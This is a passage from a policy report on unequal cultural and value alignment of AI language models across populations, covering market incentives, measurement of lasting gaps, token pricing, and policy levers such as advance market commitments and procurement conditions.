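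| Switzerland | 9 million people | High per person | Plenty, except in Romansh | Public computing | University team, and the models it borrowed | Performance in Romansh |
| Southeast Asia, through Singapore | Hundreds of millions of people | Uneven | Little in Burmese, Khmer or Lao | Singapore's S$70 million programme | Mostly foreign base models | Performance, and better scores on everyday Filipino situations |
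| China | 1.4 billion people | Large | Plenty | State and company money | Regulators on politics, nobody in particular on family life | Performance, with political limits and American-leaning everyday values |
| Hausa speakers | 90 million speakers | Small | Very little web text | Foundations, foreign governments and companies | Model companies | Fairly good translation; little evidence on values |

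### Which incentive explains each case

Spending power helps explain why China has strong models and Hausa speakers are still waiting for them, but the number of speakers alone explains very little. In the dialogue games that Hakimov and colleagues ran, GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 79.1 in Arabic, which has hundreds of times as many speakers and is the language of several rich states. Claude Opus 4.8 had its lowest score of the 30 languages in Arabic, at 69.1. No native speaker checked the Maltese or Arabic translation of the games, so the translations may account for part of the difference. The Maltese score still fits best with the idea that a very capable model learns small languages as a by-product.

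India's place in the order depends on expected revenue. Shivam (2026), in *India leads mobile app downloads, usage, but spending gap persists*, gives an estimate of about 3 cents earned per app download in India and over 20 cents in Southeast Asia or Latin America. OpenAI hired 261 experts to write a test about India, even though current revenue would have favored starting with Indonesians and Brazilians. Growth helps explain that choice, since Indian spending in AI apps more than tripled in 2025.

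The United Arab Emirates owes its early place to capital. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the country as the first that will enable ChatGPT nationwide, and also mentions an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. That money is for the American economy as a whole, but few other countries of 11 million people could offer anything similar.

Iceland and Estonia are too small to matter much as markets, but both gave OpenAI something it could use elsewhere. Iceland's volunteers helped it test a cheap way to improve a model's performance in a language, and Estonia's schools gave it a national trial to show other ministries. Switzerland and Singapore come early because of public budgets, though public money doesn't buy the performance that a rich market gets. The small version of Apertus 1.5 scored 16.2 in German in the games, against 90.7 for GPT-5.4.

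None of these incentives has reliably produced value alignment. Even Chinese models make everyday judgements that resemble Americans' more than Chinese people's. Singapore's funding of SEA-LION gave Filipinos the closest thing to a measured gain, which is the model's higher score on situations from Filipino life.

### A test for a lasting gap

A poor fit today may be only a delay. Value inequality is durable if the gap persists over several model generations after the models have come to work equally well in the population's language. For a population p and a model generation t, one way to measure the gap is

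gap(p, t) = [D(p, t) − M(p)] − [D(r, t) − M(r)],

where D is the average distance between the model's default answers and people's answers, M is the smallest distance that any single set of answers could achieve, and r is the population that models fit best. Subtracting M matters because people disagree, so even the best answers leave some distance, and a divided country has more of it than a united one.

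In the invented survey about ageing parents, the model's reply was 0.45 from the country of duty and 0.25 from the country of choice. The best possible reply would be 0.25 from either country, so all of the 0.20 gap was avoidable. If three successive model generations worked at least 95% as well in the language of the country of duty as in that of the country of choice, and the gap stayed near 0.20, it would count as durable. If the gap instead fell to 0.12 and then 0.05, that would point to a delay. These thresholds are judgement calls, but someone should set them before looking at the results.

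For many languages the count can't start yet. *M-GATE* (2026), which compares 82 model configurations, found that average translation scores in low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across releases. The best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores in high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. Performance in low-resource languages also depends heavily on which model people can get. On medical questions, *HealMed* (2026) found that commercial models were the most stable across languages. The best of the other models, a Qwen model, was 21.7 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six better-resourced languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 in a group of African and South American languages, and the next best model scored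 43.7.

Chinese is a better candidate for the test. GPT-5.4 scored 91.3 in Chinese and 91.8 in English in the dialogue games, so by that measure its performance in the two languages has converged. Haslett and colleagues, and Luther and Brown, still found American-leaning answers in models up to GPT-5. But the two groups used different questionnaires, and settling the question would require repeating one test over three generations of models.

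*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses a two-dimensional map to compare the values of successive Qwen models, all from one company. Early and small models scatter widely and partly overlap with people's values, while later and larger ones form tight clusters. If the map is accurate, newer models are becoming more uniform, which would not help populations whose values are far from the clusters. But tight clusters on the map are weak evidence of uniformity, because reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances.

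The size of the gap between countries also depends on the form of the questions. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well models' answers aligned with five English-speaking countries and with 70 others. When models wrote free answers without being told anything about the user, the English-speaking countries led by 21.8 percentage points with Llama, 26.3 with Gemma and 23.6 with Qwen. When the models chose from fixed answers, the leads were 7.9, −1.4 and 11.2. A multiple-choice survey would have shown no bias towards English-speaking countries in Gemma, so a test of whether the early order lasts should use written advice.

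### Training text that repeats the defaults

A gap could last because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to tag 5.6 million examples, about half of them training data, for cultural content such as festivals, social norms or political attitudes. The tagged share was 65% in a web collection used for pretraining, 12% in a set of instructions, 18% in a set of preference data and under 1% in a set of reasoning problems. Mathematics accounts for much of the decline, but the share also fell within subjects such as social science, where it went from 87% of web documents to 39% of instructions.

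The comparison probably exaggerates the decline. English made up only about an eighth of the web sample, far less than its share of the real web. The tagger also read whole web documents but only the prompts of the later examples, and a longer text is more likely to mention a place or a custom. For values, it matters more that most of the cultural content at every stage was factual. Preferences and social behaviour were rarer, so even the cultural examples mainly teach knowledge.

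*Polyglot Teachers* (2026) suggests how an early advantage in text could pass from one generation of models to the next. Across six languages, models wrote better training examples for other models in languages with more web text. The paper also warns that the cultural biases of the model writing the examples can spread to the models trained on them.

Synthetic text can also work in the other direction. *UPDESH* (2025) offers 9.5 million synthetic examples grounded in the cultures of speakers of 13 Indian languages, and models trained on them improved considerably on cultural tests. Synthetic text favours existing defaults unless developers ground it in other cultures, which they can do on a modest budget.

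### Writing that drifts towards the model

A gap can also close in an undesirable way, if people change to fit the model. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, on a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, plus a request for leave. About half the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, and Indians moved towards Americans' natural style more than Americans moved towards theirs.

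The changes went beyond subject matter. The leave requests contained few cultural references, but a program could still tell Indian from American ones 83% of the time when they were written without AI, and only 60% of the time with it. Writing about Diwali without AI, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while a version written with AI described family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian writing without AI chose sushi, and three essays written with AI named it, which is too few to show that anyone's taste had changed.

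A newer experiment found that AI drafts can move Japanese writers toward a more direct style and American writers toward a more indirect one. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a boss in their own language, first alone and then with two AI drafts, one direct and one indirect and apologetic. They counted polite and indirect phrases per 100 words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese score by 3.70 and changed the American score by 0.53. The indirect draft raised the American score by 4.90 and changed the Japanese score by 0.23.

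These numbers are stronger evidence of convenience than of persuasion. In both groups, on average, more than 85% of the words in people's emails came from the draft, so a draft far from someone's own style was bound to produce a large shift. The researchers also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast, and everyday drafts would probably produce a smaller shift. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini all wrote less direct drafts when prompted in Japanese. Because everyone wrote the unaided email first, the experiment can't show whether people's own style changed afterwards.

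*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's values after they had discussed dilemmas with a model. Participants' stated priorities moved from social concerns towards personal ones with all three families of models, even though the models were instructed to withhold recommendations and leave the decision to the user. A shift in that direction would matter to someone deciding about her ageing parents. But the shift was temporary, and participants' values did not detectably converge.

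Claims about whole websites need more caution. Researchers often convert texts into numerical vectors and treat a rise in average similarity as convergence. One such study, by Liu, suggested that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined its 6.06 million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. When they replaced the comments with random ones of similar length, they still found 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals, so most of the supposed effect came from changes in length. Agarwal and colleagues compared essays of similar length, so their result is less vulnerable to this error.

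### What usage records miss

The same two experiments suggest that usage data is a faint or even misleading signal of poor fit, so companies may not notice and correct the problem even for populations that use their products heavily. Indians accepted 25% of GPT-4o's suggestions and Americans 19%, so a developer that measured quality by acceptance would conclude that the suggestions suited Indians better. But Indians edited suggestions in more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one they accepted.

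In the email experiment, Americans kept 94% of the words from the draft that clashed with their style and 95% from the one that matched it. For Japanese participants, the figures were 87% and 90%. A company would need a great many emails to detect such small differences, and would have to know what to look for.

More usage therefore probably improves a model's language and convenience much faster than its value alignment. That makes it less likely that heavy users will keep widening their lead in how well models fit their values. It also means that rising use in India or Nigeria won't correct a poor fit by itself. Neither experiment tracked its data through the training of a later model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

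### Feedback between models and users

A longer loop is possible if models learn from people whose views earlier models have already influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI and N − 1 users who all estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its view already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The group ends up certain of something false if

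(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows on each round trip from the users to the AI and back. If this factor is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from real observations grows only in proportion to time. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to push the factor above 1.

That low threshold depends on the AI giving each user the same weight however many users there are. If the AI averages its users, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI's evidence more than their own. Some people may trust it that much about tax law, but fewer would about their duty to their parents. The model also concerns questions with a true answer, which many disputes over values lack.

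Lock-in is a plausible risk, but no case has been demonstrated. Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on 837,989 conversations with OpenAI models in WildChat. Among concepts related to morality, politics and religion, the variety in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among heavy users tracked individually, all six measures of variety trended downward after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage, and people may also have narrowed their topics because they had learned what the chatbot was good for.

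### Asking in English

A gap can persist even when a model knows the country and works well in its language, because many people ask in English. In August 2026, Żatuchin asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers, using internet connections in Germany, Norway, Turkey and Estonia and repeating the request six times for each combination of place and language (*The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, 2026).

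When asked in the national language, ChatGPT named local suppliers in all 24 answers and a global brand in only one. When asked in English from Istanbul or Tallinn, it named no local suppliers in any of 12 answers. Missing information about the local market does not explain this, since two of the six English answers from Tallinn mentioned that Estonian tax rules favoured a locally focused product and then listed only foreign ones.

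Location had a separate effect. When asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT mostly named German suppliers and described them in Turkish. When asked in Russian from Tallinn, it named a local supplier in four of six answers and a global one in all six, a result between those for Estonian and English. For project-management software, however, it named no domestic supplier in any language. Żatuchin suspects that the effect depends on whether national law regulates a product, but two categories are too few to tell. The study's 234 runs are also a small sample, given how often ChatGPT changes its top recommendation, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells this kind of measurement.

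Accounting software is not a moral question, but the pattern resembles the Arabic test in which prompts in English got less fitting advice.

### Transfer, prompting and personalisation

Several forces work against the early order lasting. One is transfer between languages, which narrows performance gaps without anyone paying for each language, though it does less to narrow gaps in value alignment. Rystrøm and colleagues found that in Portuguese, alignment clearly improved with ability, but in some other languages there was no consistent pattern.

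Information about the user can narrow the gap more. In *The Culture Within*, telling the models what the person valued left the English-speaking countries' lead at 20 points or more. Adding the person's country cut it to between 5.8 and 7.3 points. This improvement was much larger than the one Wedgwood and colleagues found when users mentioned where they were from, perhaps because one study judged free answers and the other used survey questions. An assistant that remembers a user's country and values could use both without the user having to repeat them.

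But a model's information about a country's values may be out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four recent models with surveys of 40 countries since about 1999. When the prompt named a country, the models generally placed it close to its latest surveyed position, but lagged several years behind. They understated changes that had occurred, showed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. A user whose society has become more traditional again might therefore get advice that assumes it kept liberalising. Personalisation helps most when it draws on what the user herself says.

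### Falling costs and a possible floor

Costs are the most predictable force against persistence. In the invented example, adapting a model costs $3 million and raises yearly income by $2 million in population B and $240,000 in population C. If the cost halves every year and nothing else changes, the wait in years is

log₂(cost ÷ yearly gain), rounded up.

That gives 0.58 for B and 3.64 for C, so B gets its adaptation after one year and C after four. The order stays the same, but neither wait is permanent. If costs fell by only 20% a year, B would wait two years and C twelve.

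The cost may not keep halving, because people's time doesn't get cheaper the way computing does. If the $3 million includes the $195,000 estimated earlier for a national panel of 3,000 people, and only the rest halves, the total would never fall below $195,000.

| Year | Whole cost halves | Panel cost stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 1 | $1,500,000 (B served) | $1,598,000 (B served) |
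| 2 | $750,000 | $896,000 |
| 3 | $375,000 | $546,000 |
| 4 | $188,000 (C served) | $370,000 |
| 5 | $94,000 | $283,000 |
| 6 | $47,000 | $239,000 (C served) |

C now waits six years, and some populations wait forever. For one year's gain to cover the cost of the panel, a population needs about 244,000 users at C's income, or 9.75 million at B's. Many African languages have fewer than 9.75 million speakers. Using the same panel data for four yearly models would lower these thresholds to about 61,000 and 2.4 million.

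A series of finite waits can also produce a lasting gap. If voice assistants and then agents that act for the user each need a new $3 million adaptation, C gets each one four years after A. If new products keep arriving less than four years apart, C will always lack at least one that A already has.

### Whether unequal fit is unjust

Markets leave many tastes unserved, and a company doesn't wrong C by declining to spend $3 million to earn $240,000. People have a stronger complaint when they pay the same price for worse service, or when they wait because they are poor. Both apply to some extent here, since Indians got less benefit from each AI suggestion than Americans did, and B waits because its people have little to spend.

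Equal fit would not always be just either. Albergotti describes how ChatGPT might one day tell someone who asks about gay rights, in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, that the request violates the law. That answer could match the law and majority opinion but still deny a gay resident information that human-rights standards give him good reason to expect. Where a population's values conflict with those standards, it may be better for AI to fit those values less closely.

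Human rights leave most everyday questions open, though, such as how often to apologise in an email to a boss or whether a daughter should turn down a job abroad for her parents' sake. Advice that starts from duty can respect her freedom as fully as advice that starts from choice. Universal standards therefore justify some limits on adaptation, but they don't make an American default neutral.

People within a country also disagree. In the invented survey, 80% of people in the country of duty agree that grown children must look after their parents, and 20% disagree. A daughter in that minority may be better off with the foreign default, which starts from choice. But if every model uses that default, 80% of people in her country have to ask for something different, compared with 20% in the country of choice. A local default based on duty would cut that share to 20%, the same as in the country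 of choice, though she would still need an easy way to get the other kind of advice. People can fairly expect good advice for a similar amount of effort, and a default that matches their compatriots on average doesn't guarantee that.

Some users might not want cultural differences preserved. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that people from 14 combinations of language and culture drew from stories. Human judges preferred the morals that AI models drew, even though these varied less between languages and centred on a narrower set of widely shared values. Each reader may get an answer she likes while the variety between cultures shrinks. That is a loss if the variety has value in itself, but it is harder to call an injustice to the reader who preferred the result.

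B's people have a stronger claim on outside money than C's, because they can least afford to pay and cost the least to help. C's adaptation would cost $10 a head, which its people could afford to pay through their own government.

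## Policies and industry practices that could change the order

Outsiders can change a developer's decision by raising the return from adapting a model, lowering the cost, or imposing a duty that makes it expensive not to adapt. Donors' grants for African speech data already lower some adaptation costs. The other options matter most for populations like B in the invented example, which has 100 million users but falls $1 million short of what a developer needs.

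### Paying for results in advance

Under an advance market commitment, donors promise to pay any company that delivers a product meeting a published standard, and the company accepts a cap on its price. A grant, by contrast, pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews the first large trial of this approach, which was for a vaccine against pneumococcus. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, when the bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

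Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Poor countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised to supply X million a year received

share of the fund = X ÷ 200,

which the donors paid as a top-up on its first sales. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses, giving each a claim to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Tying the money to capacity matters because, with a plain subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

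By 2018 the vaccine had reached nearly half the children in the eligible countries, and Kremer and colleagues estimated that it had saved 700,000 lives. It is uncertain how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. A vaccine for rich countries already existed in 2007 and versions suited to poor countries were in late trials, so the money mainly sped up manufacturing. The best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the vaccine alliance Gavi also bought, but without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. But the two vaccines may have differed in other ways, and all three economists had helped to design the scheme. An outside review, *Unjournal Evals*, recommended further robustness checks on the estimates.

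### A commitment for population B

Adapting a model for B costs $3 million and brings in $2 million, so a developer sure of success would accept a promise of $1 million. Suppose instead that it puts its chances at 80% and would earn nothing from a failed attempt. The promised payment s must then satisfy

0.8 × ($2 million + s) ≥ $3 million,

which means at least $1.75 million, or less than two cents per user. Sponsors have reason to be generous. By Kremer and colleagues' estimate, paying $3.50 a dose was better than paying $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse.

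The sponsor also has to say exactly what it is buying. A contract for B might contain these terms.

| What the developer must deliver | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of the model's English score in B's main language | Native speakers, with new tasks written in that language |
| Correct answers about local law, customs and institutions | Local experts, with questions the developer has not seen |
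| Default advice that closes at least half the avoidable gap in value alignment | A representative panel of 3,000 people, judging written advice |
| No large region, faith or age group worse served than before | The same panel, with extra members from small groups |
| Access for everyone in B for a year at a capped price | The sponsor |

A university or statistical agency that neither the developer nor B's government controls could run the tests. At the earlier estimate of $195,000 for a panel, the sponsor would pay about $1.95 million in total. The panel has to be separate from any the developer used in training, or the developer could pass by learning its members' tastes.

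The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* proposes a related market that would reward people for local data rather than companies for finished models. The think tank says current systems don't know, among other things, locally acceptable ways of resolving conflicts, so its scheme could cover some values. It suggests using reviewers from several similar but distant communities to stop contributors from approving one another's poor work. It would like to pay according to how much each contribution improves a service, but acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to trace that improvement through training.

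Vaccines suit these contracts better than advice does because doses are easy to count. Kremer and colleagues also warn that vaccine makers may lobby over the specification, and AI companies may do the same. A developer might push for a test about festivals and food, which its model could pass without changing the advice it gives about ageing parents.

The sponsor may also pay for something that would have happened anyway. If adaptation costs halve every year, population B will qualify without help after one year, so the $1 million gives 100 million people better service one year earlier, or 100 user-years per dollar. Population C has 300,000 users, a $2.76 million shortfall and a four-year wait, so covering its shortfall buys less than half a user-year per dollar. A donor with a fixed budget should therefore start with large, poor populations such as Hausa speakers.

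### Buying together

Small countries could do better by pooling their demand. Suppose five countries the size of C share a language. Alone, each would have to raise $9.20 per user. Together they bring in $1.2 million, which leaves a shortfall of $1.8 million, or $1.20 per user.

Countries that share a language may still hold different values. If each country had its own $195,000 panel, the joint cost would rise to $3.78 million and the subsidy to $1.72 per user. That is still less than a fifth of what each would pay alone, so the countries have no financial need to accept a single set of values. Even the language work may not carry over completely. The Center for Global Development notes that the Swahili of inland Congo differs from that of the Kenyan coast.

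Vaccine prices offer some evidence that joint buying lowers prices. In 2019, Gavi, which buys for 73 countries, paid $2.90 per dose of pneumococcal vaccine, while lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more and the US government paid $137. But pooling explains only part of the difference, because many countries in the Americas also buy vaccines jointly, and Gavi had a donor fund and poorer member countries.

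*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (Schlaepfer, 2026), by a former Swiss diplomat, argued that a United Nations meeting in July 2026 should group language needs across borders and build coalitions with more bargaining power. This would help speakers of Swahili, Malay or Arabic more than Icelanders, whose language no neighbouring country shares. But a country could benefit from a coalition without joining it. If Tanzania and Kenya paid for a model with better Swahili, Ugandans could use it too, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. A large member could also insist on its own dialect or its own panel's judgements.

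### Lowering the cost with shared data

Shared preference data is an example of the spillovers described earlier, because every developer can use it but each would rather another paid. Suppose a panel costs $195,000 and its data would earn each of five developers an extra $100,000. Together they would gain $500,000, but no developer would spend $195,000 to earn $100,000. If one developer expected to earn $250,000, it would pay for the panel, but it would probably keep the data to itself and the other four would go without. The same reasoning applies to test questions and digitised archives.

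Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that advises pregnant women and new mothers, adapted its service using more than a million real questions and answers. The Center for Global Development points out that data collected for internal use does little to help anyone else, so the next health service has to collect its own.

Governments, foundations and companies with several products can pay for shared data. Microsoft, for example, supports new speech and text collections for Europe's smaller languages through its *LINGUA Open Call*. But outside funding doesn't guarantee that local people benefit. In UNDP's *Every Language Matters*, Nii Longdon Sowah of the University of Ghana says that foreign-funded projects create most language data and rarely make it available to the communities whose languages they record. A funder can prevent this by requiring projects to publish the data in a form that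 local developers can use, though the community may then be unable to sell it.

Archives raise the same conflict. Schlaepfer suggests that broadcasters and national archives let AI companies use their collections only if the companies make commitments on performance and safety in the collections' language. The Center for Global Development prefers open access, because a fee or condition may lead developers to leave the language out. The better policy probably depends on how much developers want the material. A coalition holding decades of Arabic broadcasts could bargain for such commitments, but a company could easily do without an archive in Maltese.

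Shared tests are cheaper still, but they are scarce. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) cites a Microsoft survey that found only one benchmark for many languages with millions of speakers. Translated American tests are a poor substitute. For example, a translated health test may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. For the Samiksha tests, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers to learn which words people use and how long they want replies to be. The owners of such tests should keep some questions secret, since published questions may end up in training data.

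Free data and tests would have to replace a third of the adaptation cost for B, and 92% for C, before a developer would go ahead without a subsidy. Shared data alone will therefore rarely be enough for the smallest populations, but it reduces what their governments have to pay.

### Publishing results by language and population

Customers can reward a better fit only if they can see it. If developers had to publish how closely their models' default advice matched people's views in each country, a ministry or newspaper in Jakarta could compare suppliers, and a company with a poor result would risk losing business. In the investment rule, publishing these results would raise the share of a user's margin that depends on adapting the model.

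European law does not require such results. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their testing and its results and give this to regulators on request. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the documents must contain, including fuller evaluation results for models that pose systemic risks, but the list does not include results by language or population. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, which according to the law firm Shoosmiths covers its linguistic and demographic characteristics. The summary could show how much Maltese went into a model, but it would not show how well the model answers in Maltese.

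No law passed in 2026 appears to go further. The closest is a voluntary pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies signed at India's AI summit in February. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian start-up Sarvam among the signatories. They promised to evaluate their models in more languages and cultural settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues call this an essential first step but worry that companies will comply only superficially. They want companies to publish detailed results and stop threatening independent testers with legal action.

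A binding version could fail if companies chose their own tests, because the result can change depending on which questions are selected, as with IndQA, and whether answers are written or multiple choice. A regulator would therefore have to require that tests assess written advice, use a representative panel and be run by an outside tester. Fifty national panels would cost just under $10 million at the earlier estimate, and every developer could be tested against the same data.

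Publishing scores would most help populations that companies already want as customers. Indians can switch between ChatGPT and Gemini, so a company would lose business over a bad score there, but it would lose very little over a bad score in Fongbe.

### Prices that do not depend on token counts

Per-token billing raises prices even more in many Indian languages than it does in Finnish or Maltese. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 translated sentences for 25 combinations of Indian language and script, and estimated the monthly bill for a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations on GPT-4o. The table converts their rupee estimates to dollars and adds Santali by the same method.

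| Language | Tokens compared with English | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $600 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | $944 |
| Marathi | 1.82 | $1,089 |
| Odia | 5.01 | $3,004 |
| Santali, in its own script | 13.72 | $8,232 |

The figures assume that customer-service chats split into tokens as the test sentences do. Posts in Hinglish need only 1.28 times as many tokens as their English translations. OpenAI has narrowed the gap with English for most of these languages, including Marathi, which needed five times as many tokens as English with GPT-4. But the gap widened slightly for Santali, and Câmara (2026) found in *Inherited Weights* that Amharic still needs 6.8 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

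The most direct reform would divide the price per token by the ratio in the table:

price per token in language ℓ = English price ÷ (tokens needed in ℓ ÷ tokens needed in English).

Under this price rule, an Odia conversation would cost the same as an English one, and the company would absorb the difference. Suppose running the model costs the company half of what it charges in English. It would break even on a language that needs twice as many tokens and lose money on anything above that. Of the 25 combinations, 17 fall below the line. In Odia, the company would take in $600 a month and spend about $1,500, so each new Odia user would add to its losses. Unless the rule also required the company to serve Odia speakers, it could lead the company to drop the language.

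The rule would also give the company a strong reason to build a better tokeniser, which is clearly possible. The tokeniser of Sarvam's two largest models needs only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and 1.81 times as many for Santali. At those ratios, the company in the example would make a profit in both languages. Retraining may not be necessary. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, added new tokens to a finished Llama model for 12 languages and found that the model's internal representation of a text often stayed similar. They tested a very small model, so the result is promising but preliminary.

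Other ways of billing have their own drawbacks. Charging by the character would give two users the same price for the same text, but charging by the token sometimes doesn't. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that a model can split identical German output in different ways, so that one user pays up to 15% more than another, and that this happens more often in minority languages. But Chinese conveys more meaning per character than English, so its speakers would pay less for the same content if charged by the character. Câmara, who runs a company that plans to sell AI by the licence or by the completed task, suggests charging in those ways instead.

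A buyer can sometimes save more by changing supplier. The same Odia chatbot would cost about $54 a month on Sarvam's model, although Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers. Equal prices would not change a model's default values or remove the other drawbacks of extra tokens. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, calculate that a model with a 128,000-token limit can take in only as much Bengali as would fit in 82,000 tokens of English. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, found that models tended to be less accurate in African languages that split into more tokens, though scarce training text could explain both the lower accuracy and the higher token counts.

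### Conditions in public contracts

A government can refuse to buy a model whose behaviour it objects to, and the United States has tried to use this power to influence models' values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and to be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

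The White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the executive order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every new contract must include the two conditions, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also request the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and details of any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Comparisons across languages are necessary only "in some instances". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

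The White House guidance is more a disclosure requirement than a test of values. It bans no particular model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*), and Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Vendors then helped to weaken it. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections, some of them to the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The phrase had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors now have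 to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately.

The government may still run its own tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of 20 October in which the Pentagon gives its buyers template language for enforcing both principles and calls compliance mandatory.

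It is not known whether any model's answers have changed as a result. The episode shows that a large buyer can get value conditions into contracts in about 15 months, and that the wording depends on who is in power and who objects. An order against one named set of ideas is itself a political choice. If a company met such conditions by changing its main model instead of making a federal version, users in Kampala would get the change too.

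A ministry elsewhere could use the same method to improve value alignment. Kenya's health ministry, for instance, might buy an advice service for family carers only if a representative Kenyan panel judged its replies at least as good as a human adviser's. A contract worth $3 million a year to the developer would by itself cover the cost of the hypothetical adaptation, because the developer would lose the full amount by refusing. Few poor countries can offer contracts of that size, which is a further reason to buy jointly. OpenAI's localisation rules limit what a government can obtain this way but still allow advice that starts from duty.

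### Comparing the levers

The costs below use the invented populations and the earlier estimates. The judgements about speed and capture are rough.

| Lever | Cost | Speed | Risk of capture | Who moves forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance commitment | $1 million to $1.75 million for B, plus tests | Years; the vaccine scheme took three from pledge to first contracts | Moderate: vendors lobby over the specification | Large, poor populations, such as Hausa speakers |
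| Pooled purchasing | $1.20 to $1.72 per user for five countries like C | Slow, because governments must agree | Moderate: the largest member may dominate | Small countries that share a language |
| Open data and tests | About $195,000 per national panel | Months to collect, then the next model | Low if the method is public | Any population, if developers use the data |
| Published results | Under $10 million for 50 countries | A year or two after a law passes | High if vendors choose the tests | Populations whose customers can switch |
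| Equal prices | Companies' lost revenue | Immediate for prices, longer for tokenisers | Low for values, but companies may withdraw | Speakers of Odia, Santali or Amharic, in access only |
| Contract conditions | Part of the contract price | About 15 months in the American case | High: the government defines good behaviour | Populations whose governments spend heavily |

Preference data should come first, because most of the other measures depend on it. Without a record of which advice people in B prefer, a sponsor can't tell whether a developer has earned its payment, a regulator can't compare models by population, and a ministry can base its contract requirements only on its own officials' opinion. A panel is also the cheapest item in the table and the hardest for one government or company to manipulate, provided that outsiders can see how its members were chosen and what they were asked.

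An advance commitment is the natural next step for Hausa speakers, since foundations already fund their language and each dollar would reach many users. Indians need published results more than a subsidy, because companies are already competing for them. A better tokeniser would help Santali speakers immediately, but they depend on India's government to include them in a panel. Icelanders have no partners to buy with and are too few to attract a donor, so their own government would have to pay.
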